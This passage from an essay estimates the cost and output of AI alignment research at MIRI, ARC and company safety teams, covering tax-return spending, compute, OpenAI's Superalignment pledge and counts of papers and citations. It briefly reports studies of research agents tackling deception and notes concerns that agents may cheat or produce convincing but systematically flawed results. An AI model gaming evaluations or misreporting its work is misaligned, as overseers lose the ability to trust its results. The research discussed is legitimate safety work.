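In the last row, management and fundraising costs are allocated to theory according to its share of programme spending, excluding grants. That share was 18% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. The cost of theory nearly doubled between the two years, while ARC's total spending excluding grants fell from $6.27 million to $4.50 million.

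The separation also creates a risk of double counting when adding up the field's spending. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives METR's 2024 spending as $8.23 million and its income as $13.64 million. ARC and METR together appear to have spent $17.3 million, but that total includes both ARC's grant to METR and METR's spending from it. Without ARC's grants, the total is $12.7 million. Salaries can also be double-counted. Kyle Scott, the treasurer of both organisations, earned $94,127 from ARC and $141,577 from METR, and both returns list both amounts, with one marked as pay from a related organisation.

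MIRI earned nearly $0.3 million a year from services in 2011 and 2012 but almost nothing in 2013, when it turned mainly to technical research and its spending fell by nearly half. By 2024 its focus had changed again. MIRI describes its research that year as work "in service of AI governance goals", and the publications it names are about evaluations and verifying international agreements. Its outreach programme produced explanatory material and media appearances. Hardly any of the $6.51 million can have paid for alignment research as defined here.

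MIRI's salary list gives a rough idea of how much of its 2024 spending went to agent foundations research. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two of the main researchers in agent foundations, received $0.82 million between them that year, about an eighth of MIRI's spending. But $0.35 million of that is listed as "other compensation", a column in which almost everyone else has less than $30,000. McAleese dates the end of MIRI's technical work to 2024, so the $0.35 million may be severance pay, which would not have funded any research that year.

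The sensible period for comparing MIRI's research record with its cost is 2013 to 2023, when MIRI spent $43.6 million. This is an upper limit on its research spending, because some of the money went to other activities. ARC spent at most $4.7 million on theory from 2022 to 2024, counting its entire 2022 budget as theory.

### Spending per head

Spending per head is easy to calculate from the number of employees on the return. The 2022 counts are from Intellispect, another site that reproduces tax data, and the later ones are from the returns.

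| | Employees | Spending per employee |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2022 | 32 | $167,000 |
| MIRI, 2024 | 28 | $232,000 |
| ARC, 2022 | 8 | $178,000 |
| ARC, 2023 | 28 | $224,000 |
| ARC, 2024 | 38 | $238,000 |

The similarity between these figures means very little. The form counts everyone who was on the payroll at any time in the year, including operations staff and people who left in January. This is why ARC's count rose to 38 in the year it lost its evaluations team. ARC's spending in the same row also includes the grant to METR. Without that grant, the $238,000 would be $118,000.

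Cost per researcher is more useful than cost per employee. ARC's 2024 return lists four researchers and a president, Jacob Hilton, who also does research. ARC's staff page also lists five full-time researchers, though not all the same people. Dividing the $2.13 million for theory by five gives about $427,000 per researcher. The true cost per full-time equivalent was probably lower, because ARC also hosted about eight visiting researchers that year, and their time should be counted too. For MIRI in 2022, McAleese's count of 10 researchers gives $533,000 per researcher, more than three times the cost per employee.

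Spending figures can also omit unpaid labour. Siviq's copy of ARC's 2023 return lists Paul Christiano, then chair of the board, as working 40 hours a week for no pay. If he spent those hours on theory, ARC had an unpaid researcher-year, which could be a fifth or a quarter of all the work in such a small group. Form 990 also leaves out donated services and facilities, which audited accounts generally include. ARC's audited expenses in 2023 were about $0.7 million higher than those on its return, which such donations may partly explain.

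### Estimating what a company team costs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish their safety budgets. The best-known figure from any of them is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI. This is a share of hardware rather than a dollar amount, and it does not include salaries.

The usual way round this is to multiply:

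team spending = number of researchers × full cost per researcher

The full cost is salary plus benefits, equity, support staff, overheads and computing power. Computing power could cost more than all the rest and needs its own estimate, so the figures here leave it out. The table groups the remaining costs into three components, and all of its amounts are guesses.

| Yearly cost per researcher | Low case | High case |
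|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Equity, valued when granted | $50,000 | $700,000 |
| Benefits, support staff and overheads | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

The nonprofits' spending gives the low case some support. ARC paid its five researchers an average of $228,000 in 2024, including benefits, and paid Hilton $341,000. A company that recruits from the same small group of people is unlikely to offer much less. ARC's other expenses were about $200,000 per researcher, not far from the $150,000 assumed here.

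The high case is much less reliable, mostly because of equity. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $300,000 and the company's value then triples. The shares are now worth $900,000, but the original $300,000 is closer to what the company thought it was paying for a year of research. Using today's value would also make the same past work look more expensive each time the company's value rose.

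Headcount is the other uncertain term. The table uses McAleese's narrow counts from 2025 and, where they exist, the broader counts from 2026.

| Team | Researchers | Low case, $ million | High case, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, narrow | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Anthropic, broad | 119 | 60 | 179 |
| OpenAI, narrow | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| OpenAI, broad | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Google DeepMind, narrow | 30 | 15 | 45 |

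The estimate for Anthropic runs from $20 million to $179 million a year, with the definition of safety staff and the cost each contributing a factor of three. For OpenAI, the definition matters much more than pay. Better salary data would only narrow its range from a factor of 40 to a factor of 13, so finding out what the 200 people do would improve the estimate more. The broad rows probably also overstate the high case, since they include many people who are not researchers and may be paid less.

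Even by the narrow counts, the companies spend far more than the theory groups. The three teams together have 85 people and would cost between $42.5 million and $127.5 million a year. They would take between four months and just over a year to spend the $43.6 million that MIRI spent from 2013 to 2023. Adjusting for inflation wouldn't change the comparison much.

### Converting money into comparable labour

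A million dollars buys more hours at ARC than at Anthropic, and it bought more hours in 2013 than it does now. Economists who study research have a standard adjustment for this. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether the same rate of technical progress now takes more research than it used to. Their spending figures covered several decades of rising wages, and mixed senior scientists with technicians and equipment. To put everything into one unit, they divided by the going wage for highly educated workers:

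effective researchers = research spending ÷ wage of a skilled worker

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the going wage for skilled workers. If that wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million has 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 people at that wage or 40 people and a lot of equipment. Using this measure, the paper found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

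The same calculation works for alignment teams. The table compares ARC's theory group in 2024 with Anthropic's team on the narrow count. Average pay includes equity, and the table uses ARC's average of $228,000 as the going wage.

| | ARC theory | Anthropic, low case | Anthropic, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Spending | $2.13 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Average pay | $228,000 | $350,000 | $1,200,000 |
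| Effective researchers at ARC's wage | 9.4 | 88 | 263 |
| Effective researchers at each team's own wage | 9.4 | 57 | 50 |

ARC's 5 researchers count as 9.4 effective researchers because, for every dollar it paid them, ARC spent another 87 cents on visitors, rent, management and other costs. Anthropic has 8 times as many people as ARC, but 9 to 28 times as many effective researchers when both are measured at ARC's wage. If the two teams had the same output per head, Anthropic's output per effective researcher would be 15% lower than ARC's in the low case and 72% lower in the high case.

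Whether that result is fair depends on why Anthropic pays more. Using one wage for everybody assumes pay follows ability, so someone who earns $1.2 million contributes as much as five people on ARC's average. Some of the difference in pay may well reflect ability. But companies with products to sell also want engineers who can train large models, and a safety team has to match their offers even if the engineer is no better at alignment research. People at nonprofits may also accept less because they prefer the work. In both cases, a common wage overstates the company's labour input.

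MIRI's pay records show how poorly pay can track labour. Yudkowsky's pay, including benefits, rose from $198,000 in 2022 to $585,000 in 2023, according to ProPublica. Dividing by a wage of $228,000 counts him as 0.9 effective researchers in 2022 and 2.6 in 2023, although he can't have done three times as much work. In 2021 MIRI paid Edward Kmett, an employee, $610,000 and its president, Nate Soares, $139,000, so Kmett would count for more than four times as much as Soares. Christiano's unpaid year at ARC adds nothing except whatever ARC spent on overhead for him.

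Dividing each team's spending by its own average pay avoids this problem and brings Anthropic down to between 50 and 57 effective researchers. This method assumes instead that an hour of work is worth the same at any salary, so the result is close to a headcount with an allowance for overheads. It also gives odd results when pay is uncertain. Anthropic spends three times as much in the high case but has fewer effective researchers, because assumed pay rises faster than assumed overheads.

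The method worked for Bloom and his co-authors because they followed whole industries over decades, where the wage mainly had to correct for rising pay. For two alignment teams in the same year, the choice of wage mainly determines how the pay gap between them is treated, which is what is in dispute. The method is more useful for MIRI's long history, where a salary of $125,000 for Yudkowsky in 2017 and one of $600,000 in 2024 each paid for one person's work. A donor choosing where to give can skip the conversion, since they have to pay the going salary whatever the reason for it.

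## Counting computing power and AI agents as inputs

A researcher-year at MIRI and a researcher-year at Anthropic can involve very different amounts of hardware. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty needed no model training. Researchers testing inoculation prompting have to train a model and measure its behavior for each variation they try. The number of variations they can test in a year depends partly on their access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

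Headcounts and salary bills both leave out computing power. If Anthropic's narrowly counted team of 40 people spent as much on computing power as on everything else, its estimated yearly cost would double from $20–60 million to $40–120 million. ARC's $2.13 million for theory in 2024 should already include any computing power it paid for.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

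Less than a year later, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and management routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that the leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of computing power, but it doesn't show how much the team used.

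According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Any share of the 2023 hardware from 1% to 20% in the team's first year would therefore have been consistent with the promise.

In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked what OpenAI was doing to keep the commitment and, if it wasn't, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

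The 2023 announcement only partly supports Altman's reading. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it had not reserved all of the computing power for Superalignment. But it committed the 20% to aligning superintelligence, and described its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional to the new team's work. Counting that additional work towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

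Calculating a productivity ratio for OpenAI's Superalignment team requires knowing how much computing power the team used, which OpenAI has not published. Dividing the team's results by the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power would count GPUs the team never had.

### Separating skill from hardware

Economists deal with several inputs at once by using a production function, a formula that gives the output expected from each combination of inputs. A common form is

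output = A × Lᵃ × Cᵇ

where L is labour in researcher-years, C is computing power, and A is a productivity term that covers everything else, such as good ideas, judgement and tools. The exponents a and b show how strongly output responds to each input. If they add up to 1, doubling both labour and computing power doubles output, and dividing by L gives

output per researcher-year = A × (C ÷ L)ᵇ

Output per person can therefore be high because A is high or because each person has a lot of computing power. In the invented example below, A is 1 for both teams and both exponents are one half, so output is the square root of L × C. Each researcher costs $500,000 a year and each unit of computing power costs $250,000.

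| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 10 |
| Units of computing power | 40 | 10 |
| Results in a year | 20 | 10 |
| Results per researcher-year | 2 | 1 |
| Results per unit of computing power | 0.5 | 1 |
| Results per $ million | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Team X looks twice as productive per person, but only because each of its researchers has four times as much computing power. It looks half as productive per unit of computing power, and the teams are equal per dollar. This last result depends on the prices I chose for the example. If computing power cost half as much, Team X would produce more per dollar.

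Nobody has measured the exponent b for alignment research, and the conclusion depends on it. If b were one quarter instead of one half, four times the computing power would raise output per person by only about 40%. Team X's twofold lead would then mean that its A was also about 40% higher, so its researchers would be getting more from the same resources. Estimating b would require records of the same team working with different amounts of computing power. OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets for Superalignment might have been usable for this, since one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

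The formula is less useful for comparing ARC with Anthropic. If b is above zero, it predicts no output from a group with no computing power, so a theory group needs a separate formula with b close to zero. The two values of A then have different units. If b is one half for an empirical team, measuring computing power in GPU-hours instead of GPU-years would divide that team's A by about 94 (the square root of the number of hours in a year) but leave the theory group's A almost unchanged. Total cost, including computing power, at least puts both groups in the same unit.

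### Agents that do research

The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work, so that computing power would in effect become labour. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he and his co-authors have tried a version of this plan. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic announced the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

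A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any score. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

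The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if at least one test showed no improvement. The rules also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

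For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents' best methods for all ten failures also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen.

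Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, which is a serious handicap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, and a researcher who saw such a result would normally fix the problem and try again. For each failure, the agents also had about 150 scored attempts, while people supplied about four ideas. If all the scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. This is only a rough guide because the agents' attempts weren't independent, but it shows that more attempts alone can produce a large lead.

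Cheap attempts are still an advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 excludes the GPUs used for training, though 150 half-hour runs take only 75 GPU-hours. It also excludes the time of the people who chose the tests, built the system and checked for cheating, which may well have cost more than the agents did.

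In a further test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The human ideas therefore seem to have added little on these problems, although both sets of agents could read the human literature.

These results concern failures that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents doing such research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues' study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title describes more fairly what it tested.

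Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors. This is the company's own account of AI development in general, and it gives no way to divide an alignment team's results between people and agents.

### Three ways to count an agent's work

Someone comparing a team in 2020 with a team in 2026 that uses AI agents can ignore the agents, count their cost, or convert their work into human hours. Suppose ten researchers produced 20 results in 2020, and ten researchers with agents produced 60 in 2026. The agents ran for 100,000 hours in total at $4 an hour, and each researcher cost $500,000 in each year.

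Converting agent-hours to human hours requires a rate, and the study by Chen and colleagues supports at least three. An agent-hour costs $4 and a human hour $150, so by cost an agent-hour is worth 0.027 human hours. By performance, it is worth about 0.25 human hours, because five agents took 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, to outperform the best human idea, which took someone up to eight hours. But that idea was the best of about four, on which people spent up to 34 hours in total. Counting all of that time, an agent-hour is worth about one human hour. The comparison below uses these rates and assumes 2,000 working hours in a researcher-year.

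| Treatment of agents | 2020 | 2026 | 2026 relative to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them (results per researcher-year) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Count their cost (results per $ million) | 4.0 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Convert at 0.027 human hours | 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Convert at 0.25 human hours | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Convert at 1 human hour | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Productivity either triples or halves depending on how many human hours an agent-hour counts as, although the people and the results are the same in every row. If an agent-hour counts as more than 0.4 human hours, the 2026 team looks less productive than the 2020 team.

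Leaving agents out of the inputs makes sense for someone who wants to know how much a limited supply of alignment researchers can produce. It is misleading as a test of skill or of a research philosophy, because it credits people with the agents' work. MIRI's researchers did most of their technical work before such agents existed, so a comparison that ignores agents would favour Anthropic's 2026 team even if its researchers were no better.

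Counting the cost suits a funder, and bills are easier to find than a record of who did what. This matters because much of the help from AI comes in small pieces. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results with some human supervision. But a company that runs its own models pays less than its customers do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a mathematical result on the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026, after about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours. One outside estimate puts the run at several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, with a guess of about one million for OpenAI's own cost.

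The same run shows that converting agent-hours to researcher-years can give a badly wrong figure. If every agent worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 researcher-years at one human hour per agent-hour. At $500,000 per researcher-year, the run's estimated cost would pay for only 2 to 20 researcher-years. The run also shows that theory work can now use a lot of computing power, so a theory group using agents on this scale would need the same accounting as an empirical team.

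All three treatments should count human checking as an input. Gusev and Bernal Neira had agents work on several fields of optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had material that they estimate would take them months to review in full. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. If a team counts such material as output before anyone has reviewed it, the 2026 figure includes results that people still have to spend time checking.

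The safest way to compare output across these years is to report human researcher-years and spending on agents separately, and to include that spending in any ratio based on money. Converting agents' work to human hours is worth attempting only where people and agents have done the same task under the same conditions, with the same chance to revise their work.

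## Counting the output

The main things to count are papers, forum posts, citations, problem statements and proofs, and usable techniques. Theorists have published much of their work as forum posts, while company teams more often write papers, many with long author lists. Counting only papers or only posts can therefore decide a comparison between MIRI and Anthropic, regardless of what the work contains.

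### Papers

To count papers, an assessor chooses a date range, a definition of the topic, and which conference proceedings, preprint archives or company websites to search. The count usually favours empirical agendas, because the large machine learning conferences mostly publish experiments.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language and ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model read every title and abstract and kept anything that might concern safety or ethics. A second version of the model, with longer instructions, then read the papers the first had kept and dropped those that mention the subject only in passing. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics such as benchmark scores.

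In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched a similar set of conferences for keywords. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000, about 12% of the total, in 2025. Their safety words include "safe", "harm" and "risk", as well as terms for topics such as fairness and misinformation. They had too many matches to check by hand, so they used narrower phrases to avoid false matches.

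The two counts differ in growth as well as size. Silva and Oduro found only 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 together, so their count grew more than tenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the keyword count grew a little over threefold. Different definitions of safety probably explain most of the gap, since Silva and Oduro classify fairness as ethics and give general reliability its own category. They also compared their labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who treat robustness and verification as safety. Silva and Oduro's model labelled only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety.

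Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva and Oduro count, 761 are on interpretability and 37 are on agent foundations. The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences, calculated from its share of safety papers, changed little, from 6 in 2020 to 8 in 2025. That share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because researchers published far more on other safety topics, and Silva and Oduro write on the basis of this fall that agent foundations "almost disappeared".

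Conference counts miss some empirical work too. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on control in six years, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work on it. Most of that work probably appeared in workshops, preprints and company reports, which the count leaves out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) partly addressed this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to a collection of peer-reviewed work. The combined collection has 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025.

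*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It included relevant papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author gave the company as an affiliation. Improving human feedback was the main topic of 31 papers and interpretability of 19. An earlier version of the study missed some papers because of errors in the code. A web summary from the publisher, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a total of 61, apparently from that version, which understates the companies' output by almost a quarter.

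In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 from six US universities. Their company total is much higher than 80 partly because they added Meta and Microsoft, covered more years, and included research on bias and on products already in use. They also counted a paper if any author worked at one of the companies.

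Strauss and colleagues took most papers from OpenAlex, a free database of research. OpenAlex contained nothing from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and counted research blog posts as well as papers. They left out system cards, where OpenAI reports much of its safety work.

| Count | What it covers | Period | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
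| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, classified by a language model | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Large AI conferences, matched by keyword | 2025 only | over 2,000 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Peer-reviewed papers, plus preprints from 35 sources | to July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities | January 2020 – March 2025 | 1,178 |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three companies | January 2022 – July 2024 | 80 |

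### Papers with several authors

Under full counting, an organisation gets credit for one paper whenever a member of its staff is an author. Fractional counting gives it only part of the paper:

share of a paper = the organisation's authors ÷ all authors

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with half a paper and half of its citations.

Suppose that a company team publishes three papers in a year. The first has five authors, all from the team. The second has four authors, two of them from the team, and the third has ten, one of them from the team. The team has 3 papers by full counting and 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 by fractional counting. A theorist who writes two papers alone has 2 by either method, so the team is ahead of the theorist under full counting but behind under fractional counting.

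Fractional counting is better for a productivity ratio because the denominator includes only the researcher-years of the organisation's own staff. With full counting, the company team would get credit for the whole third paper, even though the ratio leaves out the time of its nine outside authors.

For generative AI research of all kinds, fractional counting reduced the companies' total by 29%, from 2,157 papers to 1,527, and the universities' total by 41%, from 6,104 to 3,578. A comparison based on full counts would therefore overstate the universities' output relative to the companies'. Fractional counting still gives equal credit to the person who ran the experiments and to a senior colleague who contributed little.

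### Forum posts

Posts on the Alignment Forum are easy to collect, but counting them favours theory. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered 2,138 of them for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), along with 707 alignment papers from arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers before peer review. They used a clustering program to sort the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, then named the groups. "Alignment foundations", which covers conceptual and formal work, had 988 articles, and "tool alignment", which covers systems such as language models, had 593. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

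Theory is therefore the largest group in one dataset and less than 2% of the other. The two studies cover different years, and agent foundations is a narrower category than alignment foundations, but the choice of venue must account for much of the gap.

A post may contain a full result or a few paragraphs of commentary, so it is a poor substitute for a paper as a unit of output. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had 95 articles in the alignment foundations group, while Jacob Steinhardt, the most prolific author in tool alignment, had 20. This difference does not show that Garrabrant was almost five times as productive. An assessor could ask reviewers to sort a random sample of posts into full results, partial results and commentary, and then count only the first two.

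A few people's posting habits can also determine the total. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations wrote up to 45% of its articles, depending on how many they wrote together, compared with at most 13% for the top five in tool alignment. If one or two of the top foundations authors had written papers instead of posts, the field's output would have appeared to fall sharply.

Gaps in data collection can also look like changes in output. Kirchner and colleagues' first count showed a sharp fall in arXiv papers after 2019, while forum posts kept rising. They had built on someone else's list from 2020, so they suspected they had missed recent papers. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section. In the new count, papers grew as fast as posts.

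The program added 4,621 articles to the original 707. In tests, it ranked an alignment paper above another AI paper only about three times in four, so many of the additions may not be alignment research. The correction shows that the fall after 2019 was probably not real, but I would not use the new total as a measure of output.

Arb Research counts papers and posts together. Its annual surveys had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and *Methodology* attributes the latest rise to both growth and a more thorough search. The same page estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would take 300 links to 360 and leave 440 of the 500 extra links to other causes. Silva and Oduro's conference count more than doubled in 2025, and growth at that rate would take 300 links to about 660, leaving 140. The more thorough search could account for anywhere between 140 and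 440 of the extra links, so the series is weak evidence about the productivity of alignment researchers.

### Citations

Citations are a rough sign of how much other researchers use a piece of work. They favour empirical research, especially at companies. In Strauss and colleagues' data on generative AI research of all kinds, the five companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the six universities averaged 22. For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

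Part of the companies' lead may come from the size of their audience. Thousands of researchers work on language models and might cite a paper about them. Agent foundations has so few researchers that even a paper they all admire may get only a handful of citations. Field-normalised citations are meant to correct for this:

normalised score = a paper's citations ÷ average citations for papers from the same field and year

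Suppose a theory paper has 12 citations in a field that averages 4, and an interpretability paper from the same year has 90 in a field that averages 60. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average gives the theory paper a score of 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and the interpretability paper a score of 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The theory paper therefore did better for its field, despite having far fewer citations. A group's score is the average of its papers' scores.

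The result depends heavily on how the assessor defines the field. If the field were all of machine learning, and its papers averaged 30 citations each, the theory paper would score 0.4 and the interpretability paper 3.

Scores are also less informative in very small fields, because a group's own papers make up much of the average they are compared with. In a field with eight papers in a year, one paper that received all the citations would score 8 and the others would score zero. If one group had written all eight, its average score would be 1, however good or bad the papers were. This matters for MIRI, where Garrabrant and Abram Demski alone may have written nearly a fifth of Kirchner and colleagues' alignment foundations articles. Theory papers need a wider comparison group, such as mathematical work on learning and decision-making, and several years of data.

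### Problem statements and proofs

An assessor could also count the problem statements and proofs of theoretical agendas directly, though someone usually has to find them by reading the papers and posts. This measure favours theory by design. A team that shows by experiment that a training method fails adds nothing to the count, although its finding may be more valuable than a proof.

The counting rule has to stop people from raising their score with little work. One proof can contain a dozen smaller results, so only the main result of each work should count. Anyone can write a list of open questions, so a problem statement should count only after a researcher outside the group has published an attempt to solve it. The assessor could give more weight to proofs that settle a problem someone had already stated.

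Reviewers can also estimate how large each result is, as Open Philanthropy's advisors did for MIRI in 2016. Such estimates make it possible to compare a difficult theorem with a minor one, but they require reviewers who understand the subject and have no stake in the answer. They also require a random selection of results, which Open Philanthropy did not have.

### Usable techniques

Usable techniques come closest to what critics of theory say is missing. Evidence of their use appears in system cards, technical reports and the methods sections of papers. An assessor could adapt the procedure of Chalkidis and Søgaard, who collected the documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, searched them for keywords about risks, and read each match to check that the word had the intended meaning. Searching for the names of techniques instead would show which companies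 had adopted which techniques, as far as they disclose it.

This measure favours empirical agendas, because a method has to work on present models before anyone uses it. Delaney and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, and companies now use it widely because it also makes chatbots more helpful. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, was not yet developed enough to use in deployed systems in 2024. A count from that year would give debate zero, though debate was not meant mainly for that year's models.

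Counting any use by people other than the inventors also favours companies. If Anthropic's alignment team invents a method and its product team uses it, that use counts. ARC has no product team and must persuade another organisation to try its ideas. Reporting adoption inside and outside the inventor's organisation separately removes most of this advantage. Assigning credit for a technique that grew out of another group's idea requires a separate calculation.

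### Work that outsiders cannot see

In 2018 MIRI began keeping its research unpublished by default, partly because it was concerned that insights useful for alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Any public count therefore understates MIRI's later output by an unknown amount. A comparison that ends in 2018 avoids most of this problem, but it excludes most of today's company teams, which didn't exist yet.

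Companies hold work back too. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a method that makes models both safer and more capable could help competitors, and that some results might help foreign governments or people trying to defeat a model's safeguards. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Nobody knows how much work MIRI or the companies have withheld, so a comparison shouldn't assume that the two amounts cancel out.

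Public work can also be hard to count. Arb Research says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. This misses early-stage thinking in private documents and chat groups, and probably undercounts theory more than experiments.

An assessor can learn about some unpublished work by asking. Arb Research contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed to have no public output and asked what it had missed. A funder could go further and have reviewers read a random sample of a group's unpublished documents in confidence. The sample should be random because a group that chose its own documents would pick the best ones.

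If the group refuses, the assessor can still report a range. Suppose a group did 30 researcher-years of work, spent 20 of them on research it kept private, and published 12 papers from the other 10. It published 0.4 papers per researcher-year across all its work (12 ÷ 30) and 1.2 across the work it was willing to publish (12 ÷ 10). The lower figure is right for someone who cares only about what others could use, while the higher one better reflects the researchers' productivity if the private work went about as well as the public work. It may not have, because groups also keep failures private.

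### Papers written with AI

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a rapid rise in AI-assisted preprints as a sign that many researchers already use AI tools. Two of the papers that count safety research disclose AI assistance. Silva and Oduro used Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, proofread and edit. Chalkidis and Søgaard used Google's Gemini to write the first version of a plotting script.

The growth of the conferences is consistent with writing tools having increased the number of papers. According to Silva and Oduro's totals, the ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020, 8,633 in 2022 and 20,160 in 2025. The number grew by about 11% a year up to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and by about 33% a year afterwards. This evidence is only circumstantial, because many more people and much more money also came into AI research in those years, and the totals can't show how much of the growth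 came from writing tools.

Counts of proofs may change even more. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model did not prove it, but it raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. Counting proofs per person would credit the employee with a result that specialists had not been able to prove.

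A later team can have more papers per researcher-year just because papers have become easier to produce, so uncorrected counts favour recent company teams over MIRI. The safest remedy is to compare groups only within the same years.

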